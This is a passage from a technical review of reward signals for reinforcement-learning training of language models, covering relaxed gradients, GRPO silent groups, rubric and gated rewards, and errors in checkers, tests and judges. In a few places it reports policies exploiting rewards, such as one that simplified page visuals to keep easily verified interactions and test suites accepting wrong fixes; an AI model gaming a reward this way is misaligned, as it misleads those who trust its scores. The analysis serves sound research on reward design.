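At τ = 2 the estimates barely vary but are little more than half the right size. At τ = 0.1 the mean is almost exact, but the variance is about six times that of the policy gradient. Most draws at τ = 0.1 produce a blend that is nearly all one page, with an estimate near zero, while the occasional near-tie produces an estimate as large as 2.5. *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming* (2026) gives the general pattern, in which near-ties occur with a probability proportional to τ and have gradients proportional to 1/τ. The mean therefore stays finite as τ falls, but the variance grows without limit.

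Bias also accumulates over a sequence of choices. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* illustrates this with a random walk of 50 steps, each up or down by one. At τ = 1, the estimates varied little, but their average drifted further from the true derivative with every step. At τ = 0.1, the average was right, but individual estimates varied widely. A τ of 0.5 was a good compromise. A language model makes hundreds of such choices in one rollout, and each blended token also changes the input for every later token.

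The usual remedy is to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually, as Jang and colleagues did. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) found that lowering the temperature too quickly severely damaged performance in a system that learns to write small programs.

Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily remove the bias of the straight-through version. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, attributes the remaining bias to the mismatch between the real token in the forward pass and the blend in the backward pass. If a smoothed pass-or-fail check scores tokens with the steep S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−20(*e* − 0.5))), tokens at *e* = 0 and *e* = 1 score almost exactly 0 and 1, but the curve's slope at both is only 0.0009. The straight-through estimate is then about a thousandth of the right size, even at a very low temperature.

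### GRADE: a relaxation of whole rollouts

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used this approach to train a language model directly on a reward model's gradient. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and Nel trained only small added matrices called adapters. Each prompt was the beginning of an IMDB film review, and the policy had to continue it with up to 64 tokens of positive text. The reward model was a second copy of the same network with a small classifier on top, which Nel had trained on 5,000 labeled reviews. Training lasted 250 steps, and the test used 25,000 other reviews.

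| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 ± 0.344 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 ± 0.378 | 0.050 |
| GRADE with blended tokens | 0.590 ± 0.393 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 ± 0.313 | — |

The straight-through version did best, and the version that fed blended tokens forward suffered from exploding gradients. The spread is wide in every row, and the gap of 0.146 between GRADE and REINFORCE is less than half of either method's standard deviation. If the standard deviations measure spread over the test reviews, the averages are still precise because there are so many reviews, but they don't show how much the result would change if Nel repeated the training. His significance tests don't show this either, because they compare rewards from the last fifth of training.

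Nel also labels his variance figures inconsistently, as variances in the table and standard deviations in the text. Either way, comparing raw values favors the method with smaller gradients. Multiplying a loss by 0.1, for example, cuts the variance of its gradient by a factor of 100 without making the gradient's direction more reliable. A fair comparison would divide by the size of the average gradient.

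The baselines are weak as well. Nel discusses GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE but compares against neither. All methods shared one learning rate, and at that rate REINFORCE barely changed the model. KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted, stayed near zero for REINFORCE but reached 10 to 12 for GRADE. Part of GRADE's lead may therefore come from larger steps. The same reward model also supplied the training signal and the test score, so the test can't distinguish better reviews from text that this reward model overrates.

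GRADE was also slower per step. Its 250 steps took about two hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for REINFORCE, because it must backpropagate through the whole generation and the reward model. To save memory, Nel blended only the 256 most likely tokens at each position. The temperature was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but it had reached only 1.82 after 250, so the experiment provides little evidence about low temperatures.

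### Which scorers can supply a gradient

GRADE needs a differentiable reward, although Nel writes that it can optimize arbitrary reward functions. In the forward pass, the straight-through version produces ordinary text that any parser or hosted judge can score. But the backward pass starts with the derivative of that score with respect to the tokens, which a parser or hosted judge doesn't provide. Nel acknowledges in the limitations section that the method cannot use arbitrary external reward functions, and recommends PPO for rewards that need discrete text.

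*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes that with blended tokens, the score must be defined and differentiable for every blend. The straight-through version needs a derivative only at the real tokens, according to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020). An HTML parser meets neither condition because it reads only whole characters.

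GRADE also requires the reward model to use the same vocabulary as the policy. A blend gives each token a share, and the reward model has to look up its own embedding for each of those tokens. If it splits words differently, the shares won't match its tokens. This is a limit of the implementation more than of the mathematics, since *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance* starts from the same assumption and later relaxes it.

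A trainer who can read a check's code can sometimes smooth the check itself. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* replaces the step function in an if-else rule with an S-shaped curve and computes a weighted mix of both branches. For the bakery page's word limit, the trainer could replace *w* with 1/(1 + exp((*n* − 200)/10)), where *n* is a smooth word count, calculated by adding up the shares of tokens that begin a word. At 214 words the slope is −0.016 per word, so the policy learns to shorten the page. At 2,000 words the slope is almost zero again. A wider curve would help there, but it would blur the limit for pages close to it. Computing both branches of every rule also takes much more computation when rules are nested.

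Even a perfect relaxation would not help page B improve, because the failed heading check multiplies the gradient of the design score by 0. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (Zekri and Boullé, 2025) uses policy gradients because the Gumbel-softmax method requires differentiable rewards and takes a lot of memory at scale.

Some methods use Gumbel-softmax without differentiating the reward. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) lets a model reason in blended tokens and treats the Gumbel noise as the model's action. It computes the probability of that noise under the old and new weights, then updates the model with an ordinary policy gradient.

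### Fitting a network to the black box

When the scorer has no gradient, a trainer can collect outputs, score them with the black box, and train a differentiable network, called a surrogate, to predict those scores. The surrogate can then replace GRADE's reward model or score outputs for a policy gradient. The second use needs no relaxation and saves calls to an expensive judge. Most reward models are surrogates. Nel's classifier, for example, predicts the labels on film reviews, and was right on more than 90% of held-out examples.

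A surrogate's accuracy holds only for outputs like those in its training data, and training moves the policy away from them. Suppose every page in the surrogate's data has either one main heading, which passes the check, or two, which fails. A surrogate that fits a straight line through these cases would correctly predict 1 for one heading and 0 for two, but it would also predict 2 for none. Following that slope, the policy would learn to delete the heading, and the real reward would fall to 0.

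Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, measured this kind of failure without changing any weights. They had a model generate several answers to each question from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew to 48, the reward of the chosen answer kept rising, while its accuracy rose and then fell. The selection used no gradients, so replacing a relaxation with a scorer that takes little compute doesn't remove the problem. A later section covers what policies learn from such errors.

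The trainer has several defenses. One is to score fresh outputs with the black box during training and refit the surrogate to them, which costs some of the calls that the surrogate was meant to save. Another is a penalty for text that the original model finds unlikely. A third keeps the real reward in the update and uses the surrogate *S* only to reduce variance:

∇E[*R*] = E[(*R* − *S*) ∇log π] + ∇E[*S*]

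The first term is a policy gradient on the surrogate's error. It corrects *S* where *S* is wrong, and it is small and adds little noise when *S* is accurate. The identity holds for any *S*, provided the estimate of the last term is unbiased. Wang and Bui describe REBAR, a method that applies this idea with a relaxed version of the score as *S*.

### Using the gradient while the model writes

A reward model's gradient can also guide a single answer and leave the policy's weights alone. In Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, the model first drafts a complete answer. The software then adjusts the *z* values of all the draft's tokens by gradient descent on

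−λ × reward − log π(answer)

with a straight-through estimator connecting these values to the reward model. The second term keeps the answer close to what the language model would normally write, because the reward model's scores are less reliable elsewhere. The software samples a new first token from the adjusted values, and if it differs from the old one, completes the answer again and keeps the change only if the reward rises. It then moves on to the next token. Wang and colleagues report a gain of over 20% in accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark, with roughly 10 to 40% fewer model calls than strong baselines.

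Lin and Zhang intervene less often, only when the model is uncertain about the next token. Their method uses the reward model's gradient to choose one token to insert, and the model then continues from there. This is repeated several times, and the segment with the highest reward is kept. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 54.0%. Choosing the best of 64 complete answers reached 52.5%, and another sampling method reached 53.2%.

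Most of that gain didn't come from the gradient. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and drew the candidate segments from the model itself, accuracy was still 52.9%. They also found the token-level gradients noisy. Sampling the inserted token from the gradient-based distribution often produced incoherent text, so they always took the most probable token.

### Spreading one verdict over the tokens

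*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's gradient more modestly, to assign credit to individual tokens. The judge typically reads a long answer and a criterion, and writes "True" or "False". Grad2Reward uses the gradient to estimate which tokens in the answer led to that verdict and divides the reward among them, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every token the same advantage.

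Write *v* for the verdict and **e**ₜ for the judge's embedding of token *t*. The calculation takes one backward pass through the judge:

- **g**ₜ = the gradient of log *p*(*v*) with respect to **e**ₜ
- *b*ₜ = **g**ₜ · **e**ₜ
- αₜ = exp(*b*ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ₖ/τ)
- *r*ₜ = αₜ × *r*

Here *r* is the reward for the whole answer. The product *b*ₜ approximates how much the log-probability of the verdict would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. The shares αₜ add up to 1, so the total reward doesn't change. For an answer of three tokens with *b* = 0, 1 and 2, τ = 1 and a reward of 1, the tokens receive 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Each token's return is its own reward plus those of all later tokens, so the returns are 1, 0.91 and 0.67. The trainer then normalizes these returns as in GRPO, but over all tokens in the group.

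The update is still a policy gradient. The judge's gradient stops at the embeddings of the finished answer, where the formula turns it into ordinary numbers. These numbers multiply the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities, with PPO's clipping. No gradient passes from the judge through the token choice, so the method needs no relaxation. It does need the judge's weights, so the judge can't be a model available only through an API. Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original policy as the judge.

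Grad2Reward was tested on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, each with a list of grading criteria. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and a larger model as the test grader, it scored 68.9, against 65.9 for ordinary GRPO and 63.3 before training. RuscaRL, which uses the criteria to guide exploration, scored 67.0. A second grader from another developer gave Grad2Reward 65.0 and GRPO 63.0, so the gain isn't specific to one grader. The gain was negligible with Llama-3.2-3B as the policy, where the first grader gave Grad2Reward 63.6 and GRPO 63.2.

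It is less clear how much the exact formula matters. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting tokens by the size of the gradient alone. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such version scored 55.6 on ResearchQA, slightly above the full formula's 55.0, but the full formula was clearly better on medical questions. This comparison overstates the gains of every gradient-based version over ordinary GRPO, because the GRPO row repeats the untrained model's scores. On ResearchQA, that row gives 41.2, while the main results give 53.1 for GRPO with the same model.

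## What do pass-or-fail checks do to the learning signal?

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE all learn by comparing several rollouts of one prompt. A pass-or-fail check can only give each rollout a 1 or a 0, so a whole group often gets the same reward, either all 1s or all 0s. Every reward then equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for that prompt have no effect on the weights. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent.

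### How often a group is silent

Let *p* be the policy's chance of passing on one rollout, and *G* the number of rollouts in the group. The rollouts are independent, so all of them pass with probability *p*ᴳ and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ. Adding the two gives

P(silent) = *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ

If the policy passes a prompt 5% of the time, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.95⁸ = 0.66, and the chance that all eight pass is negligible. About two groups in three therefore provide no learning signal, even though the trainer has generated and scored all eight rollouts. At a pass rate of 50%, less than 1% of groups provide no signal.

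Silent groups don't bias leave-one-out REINFORCE, because its average update already includes their zero updates. But they waste rollouts, and they make each batch noisier because fewer prompts contribute to it. Bay and Yearick estimated the waste on Big-Math from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's pass rates over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be silent. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch had any effect.

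### How much a mixed group counts

Suppose *k* of the *G* rollouts pass. The mean reward is *k*/*G*, and so is the mean of the squared rewards, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The variance is the second minus the square of the first:

σ² = *k*/*G* − (*k*/*G*)² = *k*(*G* − *k*)/*G*²

so the group's standard deviation is σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. With eight rollouts it is 0.33 for one pass or seven, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for four.

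The same quantity sets the size of the update. Write *s*₊ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the passing rollouts, and *s*₋ for the average over the failing ones. Dr. GRPO gives each pass an advantage of 1 − *k*/*G* and each failure −*k*/*G*. Averaged over the group, the update is

(1/*G*) × [*k*(1 − *k*/*G*)*s*₊ − (*G* − *k*)(*k*/*G*)*s*₋] = σ²(*s*₊ − *s*₋)

GRPO divides the advantages by σ, which leaves σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋). Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Both methods move the policy toward the passing rollouts and away from the failing ones, and both take the largest step when the group splits evenly. An even split counts 2.3 times as much as a single pass in eight under Dr. GRPO, and 1.5 times as much under GRPO. GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts extra weight only relative to Dr. GRPO.

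DAPO keeps GRPO's division but adds dynamic sampling, which discards silent groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full. The next table shows the average update size with groups of eight. The policy has a single weight, like the one in the two-page example, and *s*₊ − *s*₋ is always 1.

| Pass rate | Silent groups | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | DAPO, per group kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (hard) | 66% | 0.042 | 0.117 | 0.349 |
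| 50% (even) | 0.8% | 0.219 | 0.464 | 0.468 |
| 95% (easy) | 66% | 0.042 | 0.117 | 0.349 |

DAPO keeps only a third of the groups from hard prompts. Although it seems to treat these prompts almost like even ones, their average update per generated group is 0.117, the same as under GRPO. Dynamic sampling fills the batch with useful groups without giving hard prompts a larger share of the training signal.

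Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own single weight and a starting pass rate drawn from Big-Math. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's updates are larger at every pass rate, so part of this gap may reflect step size. A version that resampled groups whose rollouts all passed or all failed learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts.

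### Four remedies and their costs

**Dynamic sampling** also requires extra rollouts in real training. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for school mathematics, reports that filling a batch could take 3 to 9 times as many samples. Some of the extra samples were in usable groups that no longer fit in the batch, so the developers saved those groups for the next one.

Results conflict on whether dynamic sampling, which discards silent groups, improves accuracy. *DAPO* reports that it reached the same performance faster. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that training went better without dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a possible reason. On a hard prompt, a right answer is almost always in a mixed group, so discarding silent groups hardly changes its average advantage.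 A wrong answer is usually in a silent group, where its advantage is zero, so discarding those groups increases its average penalty. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 5%, the penalty grows by a factor of 3.3. The paper concludes that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen more than to strengthen the rare right ones. But the advantages in each group add up to zero, so the total advantage of the right answers still equals the total penalty on the wrong ones.

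**Larger groups** are less likely to have all their rollouts pass or all fail, which leaves no learning signal. At a pass rate of 5%, the share of groups with no signal falls from 66% with eight rollouts to 44% with 16 and 4% with 64. The work of generating and scoring rollouts grows in proportion, and prompts of medium difficulty benefit little from larger groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives more rollouts to harder prompts instead of enlarging every group. Some prompts will still give no signal. On Big-Math, 11% of the problems had either no passes or only passes in 64 attempts, and Bay and Yearick assume that these give no signal at any group size. That is probably too pessimistic, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

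**Easier prompts** bring the pass rate closer to one half. A trainer can start with problems that the policy sometimes solves and add harder ones later. This requires an estimate of each prompt's pass rate, which goes out of date as the policy improves. Alternatively, the trainer can make a hard prompt easier. *P^2O* (2026) added instructions written by an automatic prompt optimizer to mathematics problems on which all six rollouts had failed. The average reward variance rose from 0 to 0.12, out of a maximum of 0.25, and 202 groups began to provide a learning signal. The policy must then learn to solve the problem without the added instructions.

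Partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts without extra rollouts. If eight programs each fail at least one of ten tests, a pass-or-fail reward is 0 for all of them, but the share of tests passed may differ. However, the trainer has to decide how much to reward partial success, and the policy may converge on programs that pass only some of the tests.

### Partial credit from a rubric

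Where no test suite exists, a judge can grade an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics written for each prompt. One version adds up the criteria, weighting essential ones at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid at 0.9. In another, the judge sees the same rubric but gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which avoids choosing weights by hand.

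Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric-based rewards with a single overall score from a judge. Their best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 clinical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so it resembles the training reward. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the training improved the answers themselves. Rubrics also helped small judges agree better with human preferences.

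In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with five to ten weighted criteria. The judge sees the passage behind the question, but the policy doesn't. The reward is the number of points earned divided by the number available. Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 different rewards if every combination adds up to a different total, but only six if the weights are equal. After training with GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model earned 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions and improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents. Bhattarai and colleagues compared it with the original model and a supervised one, which shows that the training worked, but not that a rubric works better than one overall score.

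### Gates and weighted sums

A reward that combines several checks needs a rule for turning them into one number. The web-page reward multiplies everything by the heading check, which makes that check a gate. In a weighted sum, the heading check would earn points like any other. Suppose the trainer makes it worth 0.2 and scales the rest to 0.8:

*R* = 0.2*g* + 0.8 × (0.2*a* + 0.2*w* + 0.6*s*/10)

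| Page | With the gate | With the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.696 |
| B | 0 | 0.752 |
| A, cut to 200 words | 0.82 | 0.856 |
| B, slogan as `h2` | 0.94 | 0.952 |

Page B beats page A under the sum because B's design and length make up for its extra main heading. A trainer who considers the heading rule mandatory needs the gate.

However, the gate again leaves some groups with no learning signal. If only 5% of pages pass the heading check, 66% of groups of eight contain only zeros, and the judge's scores for those pages have no effect. Adding the check to the judge's score would still separate a good design from a poor one. Once most pages pass, the gated reward takes many values again, so it still provides a learning signal where a single check would not.

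*ReLook* (2025) trains a model to write web code, using a judge that looks at screenshots. A safeguard against high scores for malformed code left rewards sparse early in training, so *ReLook* added to every prompt an instruction to write code that a browser could render. The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at the end.

A gate can also keep a policy from optimizing only the easier reward. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. In a similar run, a smaller model had quickly learned to be brief, and its accuracy dropped at first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Gating the length reward, so that only correct answers could earn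 it, worked better. With the paper's own training method, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Multiplying two scores gives a softer gate. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model uses to produce the answer. Half of the reward is the verifier's score for that answer. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's pass rate. Reasoning that scores well on quality but doesn't raise the pass rate therefore earns nothing from this half. On code benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9% with this reward and 52.3% with the verifier's score alone.

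### How normalization changes a sum

GRPO normalizes the reward after the trainer adds up its components, so a component's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting written music into programs, warns that the components with the most variance can dominate.

Suppose every bakery page in a group passes the gate, but only half meet the word limit. The judge gives half of the pages 6.8 for design and the other half 7.2. The word check contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the reward, while the design score contributes 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Design therefore has about an eighth of the word check's influence on the update, despite having three times its weight in the formula.

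Normalization can also completely hide one component of the reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, where one rollout fails both checks. If the other passes one check, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO produces the same advantages in both cases, so passing the second check doesn't increase the rollout's advantage.

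Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward component within the group, adds the results using the chosen weights, and normalizes the sum across the batch. In the bakery example, design would again count three times as much as length. This is an improvement if a 7.2 is better than a 6.8, but if the difference is chance, GDPO amplifies it. Some groups also still produce no learning signal. The paper reports nonzero advantages for three rollouts whose rewards are 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but after normalization the two sets of rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

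The experiments still favor GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format, and averaged five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row uses the same advantage as Dr. GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, and without normalization the policy never learned the format. The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may therefore matter more when the reward sums components with different ranges than when it comes from a single check.

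One component of a reward can also stop providing a learning signal while the others still vary. In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained with four rewards to judge answers. It mastered the format reward after about 50 steps, and from then on nearly every rollout got the same format score. To address this, *JudgePanel* sets a target for each component and raises the weight of any component still below its target.

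### Judges that give every output nearly the same score

A judge with a ten-point scale can be as uninformative as a pass-or-fail check if it rates nearly everything 7. A group of equal scores provides no learning signal, and when scores are almost equal, GRPO enlarges the difference. Scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 give the last page an advantage of 1.73, the same as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10 would. Under Dr. GRPO, the first group would have a hundredth of the effect of the second.

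*CogEvol* describes several cases of this problem. When the slide prompts contained only the name of a topic, the judge's scores barely separated good content from bad, and progress stalled. Detailed briefs fixed this. The team then tried to reduce noise by taking all briefs from a single generator, but the briefs' uniform style resulted in similar scores for the eight slides in a group. Within 200 steps, the policy was worse than before reinforcement learning began. Going back to several generators restored progress.

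The CogEvol team also added a random number between -0.03 and 0.03 to the advantages, so that identical scores would not leave the gradient at zero. This noise makes the gradient nonzero but adds no information, because its average effect is zero. More varied briefs address the cause of the identical scores by giving the judge real differences to score.

### Rewards for writing web pages

Recent systems for web pages combine gates, measured behavior and judges. CogEvol's reward for interactive pages is a weighted average of visual quality (0.4), content (0.3), whether the controls work in an automated browser (0.3), and the tablet and phone layouts (0.1 each). In training runs from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule, the score for games fell by 12.1 points with the earlier screenshot-based reward and rose by 5.8 points with the new one. The new reward added both the browser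 test and a gate for pages that fail outright, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

After supervised training, the 9-billion-parameter model in *WebVibe* often repeated blocks of code until it ran out of tokens. Jiang and colleagues corrected this with a gate that gave such unfinished pages a reward of 0. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average score on Vision2Web, a benchmark of multi-page sites, rose from 27.8 to 39.8. On the project's own benchmark, where the supervised model already scored 69.7, it rose only to 71.6.

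A single number still doesn't show which click failed. Jiang and colleagues recovered some of this information by using a copy of the policy that receives the browser's log and screenshots from before and after the first failed action. The copy uses these to assign new probabilities to every token of the page, and the policy learns to match them. Adding this to GRPO for the same 100 steps raised the two scores to 44.6 and 73.7.

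Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, score pages by having a software agent use them. The agent clicks, types and presses keys, a judge rates each step, and a second judge combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. With this score alone, the policy learned to simplify the visuals and keep a few interactions that were easy to verify. The final reward therefore subtracts a penalty, also from 0 to 100, when the page looks clearly worse than a reference page:

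*R* = (interaction score − visual penalty)/100

The system also records which JavaScript functions ran during each successful action. It increases the advantage of the tokens in those functions when the page scored above the group average and reduces their penalty when it scored below. Wang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 640 requests, mostly for games. Its accuracy on WebGen-Bench, which tests ordinary websites, rose from 48.8% to 56.9%, and its score on a benchmark of small games rose from 68.8 to 75.3.

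*WebCoder* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that builds and repairs a website over many steps. A verifier scores only the finished site, and the trainer divides the resulting advantage among the steps according to how much each one improved the site. On the project's own benchmark, the share of requirements that the sites met rose from 64.8% to 72.8%.

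## Where do errors and randomness in the reward come from?

The rewards described so far depend on parsers, test suites, browsers, judges and network connections, and any of these can distort the score. Some errors are the same every time the trainer scores the same output, while others vary.

### Finding and comparing the answer

A checker for mathematics problems has to find the final answer in a response before comparing it with the reference. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested a checker that took the first number in the response as the answer, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring an explicit final-answer marker cut this to 28, and a stricter rule for reading the number cut it to 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

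The comparison can also fail. A standard example, which Xin (2026) credits to Cai and colleagues, is a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference is 1/3. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin measured how common such failures are by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their value, so every rejection was a false negative. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

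The default version of Math-Verify, a popular answer-checking library, had almost no trouble with unreduced fractions like 12/36. But it rejected 37% of the correct answers that were rewritten with only whitespace or punctuation changes, such as an added period at the end. Another checker crashed on every unreduced fraction. It also allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. These results don't predict error rates in training, because a policy doesn't write all these variants equally often.

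In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a version of Big-Math four times. They collected 226,000 answers that had the required format but that a rule-based checker rejected. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these answers, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers reviewed 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all the model's answers. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model gave four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. The checker rejected about 226,000 of them, including about 87,000 that were correct. If it correctly accepted the other 774,000, its false negative rate was 87/(774 + 87), or about 10%. The rate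 is higher if some of those 774,000 were wrong or had the wrong format.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. Xu and colleagues also checked rollouts during GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems, and about 20% were false negatives. Early in training, the checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of prompts, while the two language models did so for only 35%. Many groups therefore gave no training signal only because of the checker's errors.

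Other studies of rule-based checkers report similar false negative rates for mathematics and much higher ones elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi cite averages of 7 to 14% in mathematics and 42 to 65% on general science questions. In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning from textbooks, the rules accepted 739 of the 2,492 answers that counted as right, a false negative rate of 70%. For example, they rejected rearranged equations and the symbol *k* where the reference had *k*_B. A language model decided which of the rejected answers were right, so the 70% is too high if that model accepted wrong answers. Training still uses only the rules, because they are assumed to accept no wrong answers.

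### Running the output

Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover only the cases their authors thought of. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for wrong fixes that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It found such a fix for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also reject working code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, including some whose tests reject correct solutions.

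A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) ran the tests for each candidate training task three times and discarded the task if the results differed. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of software tasks. In SWE-Gym, most of the flaky tests depended on the order in which Python reads a set, on randomized hashes or on time zones.

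Running each test three times still misses many flaky ones. If a test fails 5% of the time, all three runs agree with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³ ≈ 0.86. Flakiness also depends on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 known flaky tests up to 100 times on different hardware, and only 62 ever gave different results.

Time limits can also make the reward random. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, stops each program after 10 seconds. A correct program that needs 9 seconds on an idle machine may exceed the limit on a busy one.

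For web pages, the reward can also depend on when the browser takes its screenshot. Suppose it does so after two seconds, and the photos on the bakery page take between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds to load. The judge will sometimes see the finished page and sometimes see one with empty boxes. A longer wait fixes this page, but a page with a continuous animation has no clear finishing point. An automated browser can also fail to return any result. *CogEvol* ran 119,122 pages through one, and 1.5% of the runs did not complete.

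### How often does a judge agree with itself?

A judge usually samples its score. If it gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, its scores average 7.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49. In the web-page reward, where each point is worth 0.06, this makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.03.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) had several judges score the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge, but it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.563. On a test of summaries, its alpha came close to 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement.

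*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compared three rounds of scores for 312 outputs, made up of eight attempts at each of 39 tables. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs. The median gap between an output's highest and lowest score was 0, but the largest was 25 points. The same attempts ranked top in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables, which is more worrying for GRPO because it compares attempts at the same prompt.

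Judges score more consistently when the criterion is concrete. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), alpha was 0.934 when judges scored whether a software agent worked efficiently, and lower when they scored the quality of its plans. Averaging repeated scores also improves consistency. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade solutions to a spaceflight problem five times, and reports a reliability of 0.748 for one score and 0.937 for the average of five, where 1 means that repeated scores are identical. All of these figures measure how consistent the scores are, not whether they are correct.

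### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a Qwen model gave 80 different replies when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

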